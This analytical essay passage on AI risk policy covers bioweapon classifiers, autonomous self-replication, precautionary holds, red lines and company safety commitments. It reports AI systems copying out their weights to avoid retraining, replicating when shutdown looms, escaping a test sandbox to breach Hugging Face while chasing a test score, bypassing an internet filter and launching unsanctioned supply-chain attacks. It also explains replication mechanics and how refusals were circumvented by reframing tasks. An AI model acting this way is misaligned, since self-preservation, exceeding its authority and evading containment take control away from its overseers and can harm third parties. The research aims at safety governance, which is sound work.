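Better filters alone would not have prevented some of the safeguards' failures. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months of contractors' exchanges with its models. The company has since downgraded its February assessment. The added danger may have been small, because contractors are easier to identify than anonymous users. But no test of the classifiers themselves would have revealed that they were off.

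SecureBio found a different gap in GPT-6.2 Astra. With OpenAI's external classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and by 6 November OpenAI had supplied a version that refused every request. Every version with the full public safeguards had also refused every request. The gap would have mattered if an attacker had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted user. The quick repair supports the case for safeguards and for outside testing before release, but the 100% refusal rate doesn't measure how many attackers would be stopped.

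Safeguards, like withholding, also deny some legitimate users access. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many legitimate requests, but continued to block dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust. If that is right, many researchers had been losing access for no gain in safety. To confirm Anthropic's claim, outsiders would need to see how often each version stops a skilled attacker.

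The same protections are much less convincing against expert uplift. An expert might need only one good idea, which gives a company few chances to notice misuse. Vetting is weaker too, because the scientists most able to use the help for a weapon often have the qualifications and employers that an approval process looks for. ASL-3 security was also not designed to stop state-backed teams.

While models remain clearly below CB-2, restricted access is defensible because it lets legitimate researchers work faster and the step to a novel weapon is still an assumption. If a developer's tests could no longer rule out CB-2, that reasoning would fail, and the developer should withhold the capability from all outside users, including vetted ones, until it had better evidence. Few people have a legitimate need for a system that can develop a novel weapon from start to finish, so the condition about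 gains would be much easier to meet. Withholding would also achieve more than it does for novice uplift, because no rival would yet offer the same capability.

The developer might not have to withhold the whole model. It could leave the relevant data out of training, or release a version that routes these requests to a weaker model, as Fable does. But if the developer could not protect the full version from governments as well as criminals, it should not train that version.

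## Worked case: autonomous replication

Biological uplift leads to harm only if somebody wants to use a weapon. Autonomous replication could also start with a malicious person, but it could start with a system that its developer is still testing, in which case withholding the system from the public may come too late.

### What replication requires

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) divides the capability into four parts. An agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out long tasks, has to obtain resources such as money and computing time, get a copy of its weights, set the copy running on a new machine, and keep it running there. It also has to adapt, because machines differ and their owners may try to remove it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if the agent has copied the weights and also deployed the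 application code and the software environment in which the model runs.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, set out the danger in 2024 in its rogue replication threat model. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. A developer can switch off a model that it hosts but not copies on other people's machines, and shutting down one copy does not stop the others.

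Evading shutdown is a much harder task than copying, and a simple calculation shows why. Let s be the chance that an attempt to set up a new copy succeeds, and k the number of attempts that each copy makes before someone removes it. Each copy then leaves on average

R = k × s

successors. If R is below 1, the population dies out after about 1/(1 − R) copies in all, counting the first. If R is above 1, the population tends to grow until it runs out of suitable machines or the defenders improve. An agent that succeeds a third of the time needs only four attempts per copy to grow, while one that succeeds 1% of the time needs more than 100. A laboratory can measure s for the machines that its researchers set up. Measuring k requires somebody to fight back.

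### Copying in the laboratory

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. They told each system to copy itself to a new machine, without explaining how, and gave it ten attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the copy was running separately and answered a greeting. The two best systems succeeded seven times out of ten. One with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded three times. The count of 11 may be too low, since a system with a 10% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

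However, the conditions were easy, because people had already supplied everything that a runaway system would find hard to get. The instructions included the address of a service that allocated new machines and the credentials for using it. Both "machines" were containers, or walled-off environments, on one physical server, and nobody tried to stop the copying. The systems did work out the steps themselves, and they had to notice that some necessary software was missing.

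The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the parts of autonomous replication separately, often with simulated payment and cloud services. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI still thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources.

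A 60% success rate on the component tasks could mean a much lower chance of replicating. If replication took four independent stages and an agent passed each 60% of the time, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Retries would raise that figure, and defenders who noticed the failures would lower it. The AI Security Institute infers that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not infer that a model that can do them all is able to replicate, because the model might still fail to put them together.

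Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because they reviewed two studies, and Pan and colleagues found evidence for the capability while Black and colleagues found evidence against it. The studies conflict less than this suggests, because Pan and colleagues tested the whole process in easy conditions, while Black and colleagues tested the harder parts one at a time. Both results fit a system that can copy itself when given a machine but cannot reliably get and keep one.

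By May 2026, agents could do more of the work of replication. Air and colleagues, writing for Palisade Research, gave agents the address of a server with a security flaw. The agents had to find the flaw, break in and install a working AI model.

| Model that did the work | Model it installed | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
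| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open model. The results for Claude and GPT therefore measure skill at breaking into machines and installing software rather than self-replication. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself. In one demonstration, after a single prompt, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after the third copy.

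Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. It also needed graphics processors powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such vulnerable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. Their work therefore gives a good estimate of s for an undefended machine but almost no estimate of k.

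In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that loss of control would require systems to combine several capabilities over long periods in real environments, and that they could not do this. Air and colleagues showed agents combining hacking with replication, but only for a few hours and without opposition.

### Whether a system would start by itself

All these agents were following instructions. AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, and the experiments that do find attempts usually put the agent under some pressure. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, for example, an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed. Pan and colleagues saw some systems copy themselves without explicit instructions after they learned during an unrelated task that people intended to shut them down.

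Pressure can make a model far more likely to copy out its own weights. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Uuk and colleagues warn that artificial crises like these may elicit role-playing or ordinary problem-solving rather than reveal an underlying tendency towards self-preservation.

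An incident in July 2026 showed that a system can overstep its limits even when nothing threatens its existence. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked.

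These accounts describe agents getting into systems they had no permission to use, but they do not describe agents setting up copies of themselves there, so they are not evidence of replication. The incident still bears on one of the harder parts of replication, getting into real systems, because Hugging Face was a real company and not a target that researchers had built to be broken into. It also weakens the assumption that an agent would need some drive to survive before it escaped, since pursuing a test score was apparently enough in this case.

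In September, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Supply-chain attacks reach a victim through software the victim relies on. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. So the newer model was both more capable and more likely to exceed its instructions, at least in that test.

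### Applying the three tests

The chain of events depends on who starts it.

| Link | A person releases an agent | An agent starts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Something sets off the copying | Supported by analogy with existing self-spreading malware | Observed under artificial pressure |
| The agent has weights to copy | Observed, since open weights are public | Assumed for closely guarded weights, though an agent could install an open model instead |
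| It sets up copies on new machines | Observed on undefended machines | Observed on undefended machines |
| The copies survive attempts to remove them | Supported by analogy with malware, but untested | The same |
| The copies cause a catastrophe | Assumed | Assumed |

Replication passes the plausibility test, at least when a person starts it, but a catastrophe caused by replication does not yet pass. Copies that use up stolen computing time are expensive and annoying, but to kill many people they would have to do something else, such as attack hospitals or help someone make a weapon. A much more capable system might gain control of enough resources that people could no longer stop it, but the arguments for this are theoretical. Current evidence therefore supports safeguards, further experiments, and short delays while developers run those experiments.

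The risk cannot be quantified at present. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent could attack between 1 and 100 suitable machines before someone removed it, and that each attack had between a 0.1% and 10% chance of success against real defences. R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, would then lie between 0.001 and 10. At the low end, the first copy would almost certainly fail to replicate, while at the high end the population would grow tenfold with each generation.

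The result is also unusually sensitive to small changes in R near 1. An agent with an R of 0.5 produces two copies in all, on average, and one with an R of 0.9 produces ten. At 0.99 the total is 100, and above 1 the formula gives no limit. An error too small to matter much in an estimate of car accidents could therefore be the difference between software that dies out and software that keeps spreading. Old measurements don't help much either, since success on Palisade's task rose from 6% to 81% between Claude models released nine months apart.

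Some of this ignorance is avoidable. A developer could release agents into a closed network with professional defenders and record how long each copy lasted. This would reveal more about k than another test of copying. It would still not capture the variety of the internet, where defenders may not know what to look for.

The harm would be reversible only if defenders could find every copy that mattered. If there were 1,000 copies and defenders had a 99% chance of finding each, they would miss ten on average, and their chance of finding all 1,000 would be about 0.004%. The speed of replication makes this worse. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. But the ten remaining copies would be dangerous only if R were still above 1, and by then defenders would know about the flaws the agents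 had used.

The risk from replication also depends on how capable the copied model is. A small model can run on many machines but may not be able to do much damage. The most capable models may need specialised equipment, which is scarcer and presumably easier to watch. This protection is likely to weaken as small models improve. For now, replication meets the condition about catastrophic and irreversible harm only when the copies could themselves cause a catastrophe. A developer should therefore assess a model's ability to replicate together with the harm its copies could do, because a model that is safe to host while its owner can withdraw it may not be safe if it can copy itself beyond the owner's control.

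### Why the skill cannot be left out

A developer that worries about viruses can remove virology from the training data, but replication has no comparable subject to remove. An agent that copies itself has to move files, install software, fix errors and keep track of a long task, and customers pay coding agents to do the same things. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a system that can write better code might also write code to replicate itself.

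Pan and colleagues' results support this. Across their 32 systems, the success rate correlated at 0.69 with the underlying model's score on a general test of ability, and about as strongly with its language and coding scores. No system succeeded unless its model scored above 39 on the general test. Air and colleagues used general-purpose tools that nobody had adapted to the task.

Breaking into other people's computers is a narrower skill that a developer might try to remove, but legitimate security teams need it too, and an agent with stolen money or a careless employer could get computing time without it. Filtering the data would probably remove a lot of useful ability and only partly reduce the risk.

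Trained refusals help only a little. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time when Palisade asked it to attack the first target, but the refusals were inconsistent, and describing the task as a competition or a safety evaluation could get round them. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. Its success rate was 33% excluding refusals, and would be about 15% if they counted as failures. Refusals also do little to stop an agent from exceeding its authority during a task it has agreed to do.

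### Limiting tools, holding back a model and pausing training

Since the skill has to stay, a developer can withhold the opportunities to use it. It can deny an agent unrestricted internet access, credentials and the power to spend money, or require a person to approve each new machine. It can also keep the weights where the agent cannot read them. Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems would help. At an illustrative limit of one gigabyte an hour, copying out the larger Qwen model, which takes up about 119 gigabytes, would take about five days, long enough for someone to notice.

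That control would not stop an agent from installing a different model. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested it. A hosted model could therefore set up copies of an open model that the hosted model's developer could not switch off. The developer could still withdraw the hosted model, and the copies would usually be less capable than the hosted model.

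Steel's efficiency requirement favours limiting a model's tools over withholding the whole model, if the limits give enough protection. But the limits make an agent much less useful if it must keep asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a similar trade-off to CBS News, between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult.

The limits also have to work, and OpenAI's failed in July. Keeping those models from the public would not have protected Hugging Face, because the breach happened during testing. This is the largest difference from the biological case, where a company can usually keep malicious users away from a finished model. If agents can escape from the developer's own tests, the developer has to stop running them with tools, or stop training them, until it can contain them better.

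As a precaution, OpenAI decided in September 2026 to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, which quoted the decision, reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

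The pause suited the danger because it covered activity inside the company. It was also easy to justify as a precaution, since it was temporary and OpenAI did not need to know how likely a worse escape was. But it stopped everything, including evaluations, when the most useful thing to learn during the delay was whether the new containment worked. Testing the containment with a weaker model first would have been safer than starting with the most capable one, although a weaker model might miss a gap that a stronger one would use.

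### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, as saying that being asked to achieve a goal does not give a system permission to do anything that might help. He added that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms.

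OpenAI's decision was precautionary in the sense used here, because the company acted on observed behaviour without waiting for an estimate of the risk. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The observed behaviour was also relevant to replication, since an agent that respects its authorisation will not take over a machine it has no right to use, even if it is able to. Inaccurate reports about the agent's work would make a breach harder to find.

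It is less clear how much risk the decision removed. GPT-6 Astra, which had the high rate of unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations, was already in use. Shelving its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, made the public safer only if the new model was more likely to make such attacks or could do more damage when it overstepped. Jain said the new model was less prone to laziness than earlier ones. An agent that persists when it meets an obstacle may also be more likely to bypass a barrier that someone put there on purpose.

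Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's tests of that model covered biology, so they do not show whether it stayed within its authority. The release was consistent with the September decision if the new model behaved better or if new safeguards contained the same behaviour, but not if OpenAI had simply lowered its standard for release. Outsiders would need results from the same tests on both models, with the safeguards on and off, to tell which of these happened.

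Better scores on those tests would not be enough. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, and asked for evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals on DNA screening in about a week, which shows how quickly a score can change. A developer could keep some tests of authorisation out of training and let an outside group run them just before release.

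It would also need many tests. For illustration, if a model did a million tasks a day and exceeded its authority in only 0.01% of them, it would do so 100 times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that would take about 30,000 tests with no violations. Baronchelli adds that testing agents individually does not always show how a group of them will behave. The Hugging Face attack, the worst known incident, involved hundreds of agents, so a developer that tested GPT-6.2 Astra only one agent at a time would have missed the conditions of that attack.

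### Where to put the red line

Pan and colleagues note that international statements on AI safety commonly list self-replication among the few lines that nobody should cross. One proposal would ban AI systems from copying themselves without human approval. This rule is attractively simple and still lets an engineer ask an agent to set up more copies of a service. But it restricts the act of copying rather than the ability to copy, so if the copies can survive, the first clear violation may come when nobody can reverse it.

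The proposal could instead prohibit the ability to self-copy. That ban would have covered 11 of the 32 Fudan systems, all built on models whose weights were already public. A ban on unapproved copying would not have covered the main experiment, because researchers told the systems to copy themselves.

Raman and colleagues accept that self-replication can be a red line, but advise setting the threshold "several levels prior" so that there is a margin of safety against acting too late. Yet their list of intolerable thresholds includes a model that "is capable of self-replication or self-exfiltration", which leaves little margin if the aim is to avoid that capability.

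Moving the threshold earlier would also restrict more harmless systems. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades copying from level 0 (copying files within a working directory) to level 5 (managing replicas across many systems), with spreading across a network at level 4. A threshold several levels below level 4 would catch many harmless coding assistants. *SOCK* grades persistence on a separate scale, which ranges from a copy that stops when the program that made it stops to one hidden in the hardware. A developer could therefore set a strict limit on persistence and a looser one on copying, which would leave most useful work unrestricted.

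Anthropic and OpenAI have instead reduced the role of autonomous replication in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy first treated it as a trigger for ASL-3 protections. In 2024 it became a checkpoint that did not require them, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. Anthropic's change probably made little immediate difference, since the company had already applied ASL-3 to its leading models because of biological risks. But a company that does not measure replication against a threshold has no way to tell when those protections are no longer enough.

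The Berkeley advice is the better guide for release decisions, provided that an early threshold triggers an early response. Raman and colleagues allow for this by saying that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management instead of an immediate halt. A model that can install itself on an undefended machine should lose unsupervised access to the internet and to its own weights. If its copies also outlast professional defenders in a closed network, the developer should not release it or publish its weights, and should not run it with tools until its containment has withstood the same kind of attack. The ban on unapproved copying is still useful as a rule after deployment, because a single confirmed violation would justify shutting the system down.

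## Setting the terms in advance and deciding when to lift the hold

An early threshold is useful only if the developer decides in advance what to do when a model reaches it. Once the test results are in, a team that has spent months on a model can usually find reasons to think the test was unfair, and people who distrusted the model from the start can just as easily find reasons to keep withholding it after the danger has passed.

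### What to write down before testing

Before testing a model, a company should decide what result would start a hold, who makes the decision, who must produce the missing evidence, when the decision-makers will review the hold, and what would end it. The table gives example terms for a company that fears its model could help novices make a known pathogen.

| Term | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
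| Trigger | The model poses a severe risk | In a laboratory trial, the top of the 95% interval for the model's effect is above 15 percentage points |
| Decision | Senior leaders, as appropriate | The safety officer can start a hold alone, and only the board can end it |
| Evidence | More research | The company pays for a larger trial, and an outside laboratory runs it |
| Review | When circumstances allow | After 90 days, or as soon as a rival releases a comparable model |
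| End | The company is satisfied that the model is safe | The top of the interval falls below 15 points, or outside testers find that the safeguards stop at least 95% of simulated attackers |

These terms make it easier to start a hold than to end one, because a mistaken release could help someone start an epidemic, which would be worse than needlessly denying users access for some weeks.

The trigger needs a safety margin, for the reasons Raman and colleagues gave. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, but companies often leave it out. Suppose a company wants to act before its model can complete 60% of a set of attack tasks. If its testers may have missed 10 percentage points of ability, and users with better tools may add 15 more before the next test, the trigger should be 35%.

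It is often unclear who has the authority to start or end a hold. When Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in 2025, most described how the company would decide whether to go ahead with a model, but often left out who had the final say or a veto. OpenAI's arrangement was clearer than most. A safety advisory group made recommendations, the company's leaders could decide without it, and the board could reverse their decision. But this allowed the leaders, who are under the most commercial pressure, to end a hold unless the board objected.

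None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. An outside trial can hardly settle whether to end a hold if the company can keep the result secret.

The timing of a review should depend on more than the calendar, because AI systems improve at an uneven pace. The South Korean company Naver planned to evaluate its systems every three months or when their performance had increased sixfold. A hold could similarly be reviewed on a set date, or sooner if the evidence changes suddenly.

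### If-then commitments and limit evals

An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the company will delay deployment or development if necessary (Karnofsky, 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*). Karnofsky calls X a tripwire, which is much the same as a capability threshold.

Karnofsky reserves these commitments for risks that are hard to reduce. If a cheap measure would remove most of a risk, a company should adopt it as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. A commitment is more useful for a safeguard that takes years to prepare, such as protecting a model's weights from a determined thief.

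He also requires the possible damage to be very large. As a guide, he suggests a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but still real chance of more than $100 billion. A company should estimate this after accounting for how others would respond. A model that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because early cases could lead banks to improve their defences before losses grew that large.

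According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta's thresholds lead to decisions not to release a model or to stop developing it, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's trigger successively stricter safeguards. Stricter safeguards make it easier for a company to continue its work, but the company also needs to say what it will do if it cannot build the safeguards in time.

Most tests of dangerous capabilities are much easier than causing a catastrophe, so they are informative only when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens presumably cannot guide a novice through making one, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to do so. As models improve and pass these tests, the results stop being reassuring but still don't show that the danger is real.

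Karnofsky therefore suggests pairing each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest test that people could in principle run within a year or so and use to make a decision. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, it might still be unable to help a real attacker, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. The company should then act on the assumption that the model may well have the capability.

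A limit eval also helps testers design cheaper tests. They can look for something a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval and test that first. If the model fails, they have good evidence that it would fail the limit eval too, and they can put off the expense of running it.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is close to a limit eval for novice uplift, but it also shows why companies rarely run one. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and companies had released newer models by the time the results came out in 2026. Running such a trial for every model would delay each by months. A company could instead run it only on models that pass the quicker tests, and stop running trials once a model succeeds, since it can then assume that more capable successors would too.

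Waiting does not remove a dangerous capability. A hold can end either because better evidence shows that the model is less dangerous than the company feared, or because safeguards have become good enough to release the model despite the danger. The company should say which reason it is relying on, because outsiders need different information to check each one.

A company can set out its reasons in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Regulators in other industries have long used safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues warn that engineers designed them for mature systems, and that a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of. A safety case is probably more convincing for a narrow claim, such as that a model cannot complete a certain laboratory task, than for the claim that a release is safe overall.

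### The recombinant DNA moratorium and European law on modified crops

In July 1974, 11 researchers published a letter in *Science* asking their colleagues to "voluntarily defer" two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The researchers were seriously concerned that some of the resulting molecules could be hazardous. Their colleagues agreed, and scientists used the moratorium to assess the dangers. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, concluded that the dangers were manageable, and then resumed the experiments with agreed safeguards.

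The moratorium lasted about seven months. It covered only two types of experiment, and the people who asked for it also worked to gather the missing evidence. The meeting at Asilomar gave them an occasion to decide whether to lift it. They lifted it partly because they understood the dangers better and partly because they had agreed on safeguards.

When Paul Berg, who had helped start the moratorium, looked back on it with Maxine Singer twenty years later, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Research had also shown that genes move between species in nature, which largely removed one of the original worries. This doesn't mean the moratorium was a mistake, since nobody could have known these things in 1974 and the delay was short.

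AI companies would find it harder to do the same. The biologists were a fairly small research community, and the letter asked all of them to stop at once, so nobody who complied lost much ground to a rival. Many of the people at Asilomar who judged the experiments safe enough also wanted to do them, and AI companies have the same conflict of interest.

Hansson contrasts the moratorium with later law on genetically modified organisms. Twenty-five years after Berg and Singer's article, he found that the European Union and many other jurisdictions still based their legislation on what scientists knew in the 1970s, although knowledge of genetics, plant biology and ecology had grown greatly. Hansson blames the European Union for not following the precautionary principle, though critics often blame the principle itself. He points out that the European Commission's own guidance requires officials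 to review precautionary measures as the science develops.

Taleb and colleagues, who fear that modified crops could spread beyond control, do not share his view of the science and would presumably want strict rules to remain. But his complaint about procedure holds even if they are right, because a review can make rules stricter as well as looser. Someone who wants to keep a restriction should be able to defend it with current evidence.

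The two histories probably differ in part because of who had to act. The biologists who agreed to the moratorium wanted to get back to work, so they had a reason to produce the evidence and hold the meeting. A law remains in force until legislators find the time and votes to change it. Hansson describes a common solution, which is to include in the law a way to adjust it to new knowledge. A law on AI could, for example, let an agency update the list of tests and restricted capabilities without a new vote, though legislators would still need to limit the agency's authority.

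### GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was pausing work and slowing the model down. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

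OpenAI described this as a preliminary assessment. It paused only the activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. OpenAI was justified in acting without waiting for proof because its test results pointed to a specific danger. The pause also had a clear end, since a team could resume its work once it met the requirements.

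On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that, after more tests, it now believed Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The new evidence justified the change in classification and gave OpenAI a stronger reason for caution than it had in August.

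OpenAI began to release the model two days later. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers could use its full power. ITmedia NEWS (2026), in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に*, added that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and would open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

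Only the safeguards could justify this last step, because OpenAI had just concluded that the danger was real. There is a reasonable case for the form of release it chose. OpenAI hosts the model and can withdraw access, defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws, and many cyberattacks do reversible damage. Each of these reasons would be weaker for a model that could design a new pathogen.

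Whether the safeguards were good enough is a separate question, which depends on what share of skilled attackers they stop. The test results are more convincing if OpenAI set the passing mark beforehand. Outsiders had only two days between the new classification and the release, too little time to check the safeguards themselves. OpenAI had said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the release, lists outside evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

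A company that lifts a hold should also write down what would make it restore the hold. The list should include unsanctioned attacks like those the AI Security Institute saw in its simulations and reported later in September, since restrictions on users do little to prevent them. OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved.

Critical is OpenAI's highest level, and the company released a model that reached it, with restrictions. A later model could be far more capable, but there would be no higher level for it to cross. OpenAI would need another measure, such as how long defenders take to repair the flaws a model finds, to decide when even a restricted release would be too dangerous.

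### How far the promises bind

The best-known promises to withhold dangerous models date from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Jackson and colleagues count 16 AI developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, while 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement. The developers promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

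The commitments are voluntary, and each company defines "intolerable" for itself. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Most also avoided committing to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" that let a company keep its promise without ever withholding anything.

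California has made some of these promises enforceable. A state law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the law may encourage vague frameworks because specific promises are easier to break. A regulator could reduce this vagueness by requiring every framework to include certain terms, such as a numerical trigger and a review date.

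Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this change, since withholding a model protects few people if somebody else is about to release a similar one, as in the earlier example with a careless rival.

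The condition is least likely to be met when competition is closest, though, and that may be when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety. If two companies with the same policy were level, neither would have a lead, so neither would pause, even if both would gladly pause together. Each could instead promise to pause if the other did, but it would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

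Governments could provide that check. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal from September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, and to enforce them. An international agreement would reduce the worry about careless rivals, at least among countries that kept to it. Governments would still have to turn each limit into a test, and would face the same difficulties with margins and missing evidence as the companies do.

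Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even without a new agreement. In their view, the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law and has expanded beyond the environment to cover any threat to humanity's existence. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them.

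Lawyers still debate the exact scope of the principle, so a government could dispute the first step. Even if the whole argument is right, it has limited practical force. The duty to regulate falls on states, not directly on companies, and a government might claim that reporting requirements alone fulfill it. The argument would be more useful in a dispute with a government that had done nothing than in deciding whether to withhold a particular model.

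### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, including staff at the leading AI companies, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about red lines for AI systems that automate AI research, defining red lines as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The interviewees were divided on whether such limits were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

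One problem is how to specify the limit. A limit such as "no autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to test. Using a score on a particular benchmark instead makes testing easy, but the score may have little to do with the danger. One researcher said that a red line becomes more "decoupled" from the real worry as it becomes more concrete. Limit evals, which imitate the feared activity as closely as is practical, reduce this problem, but only for dangers that people can imitate safely.

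The researchers also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. One called it "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that governments might set a limit too early and prevent useful work over a danger that never appears, or set it too late to help. A former employee of a leading company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a fair description of their appeal, since a crude rule leaves a company little room to rationalize a release.

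Almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred these to rigid thresholds. Reporting would let governments adapt as they learned more, but a government that received an alarming report would still have to decide what to do, probably in a hurry. Governments could combine reporting with thresholds by requiring reports from the start and deciding in advance which results would lead to a hold.

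Reports would also cover the danger from models used only inside a company, which rules about public release don't apply to. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one.

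The interviews provide little evidence of how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited a non-random group of 182 people and spoke only to the 25 who agreed. The objections are still a useful list of what a proposed limit has to overcome.

### How the terms fail over time

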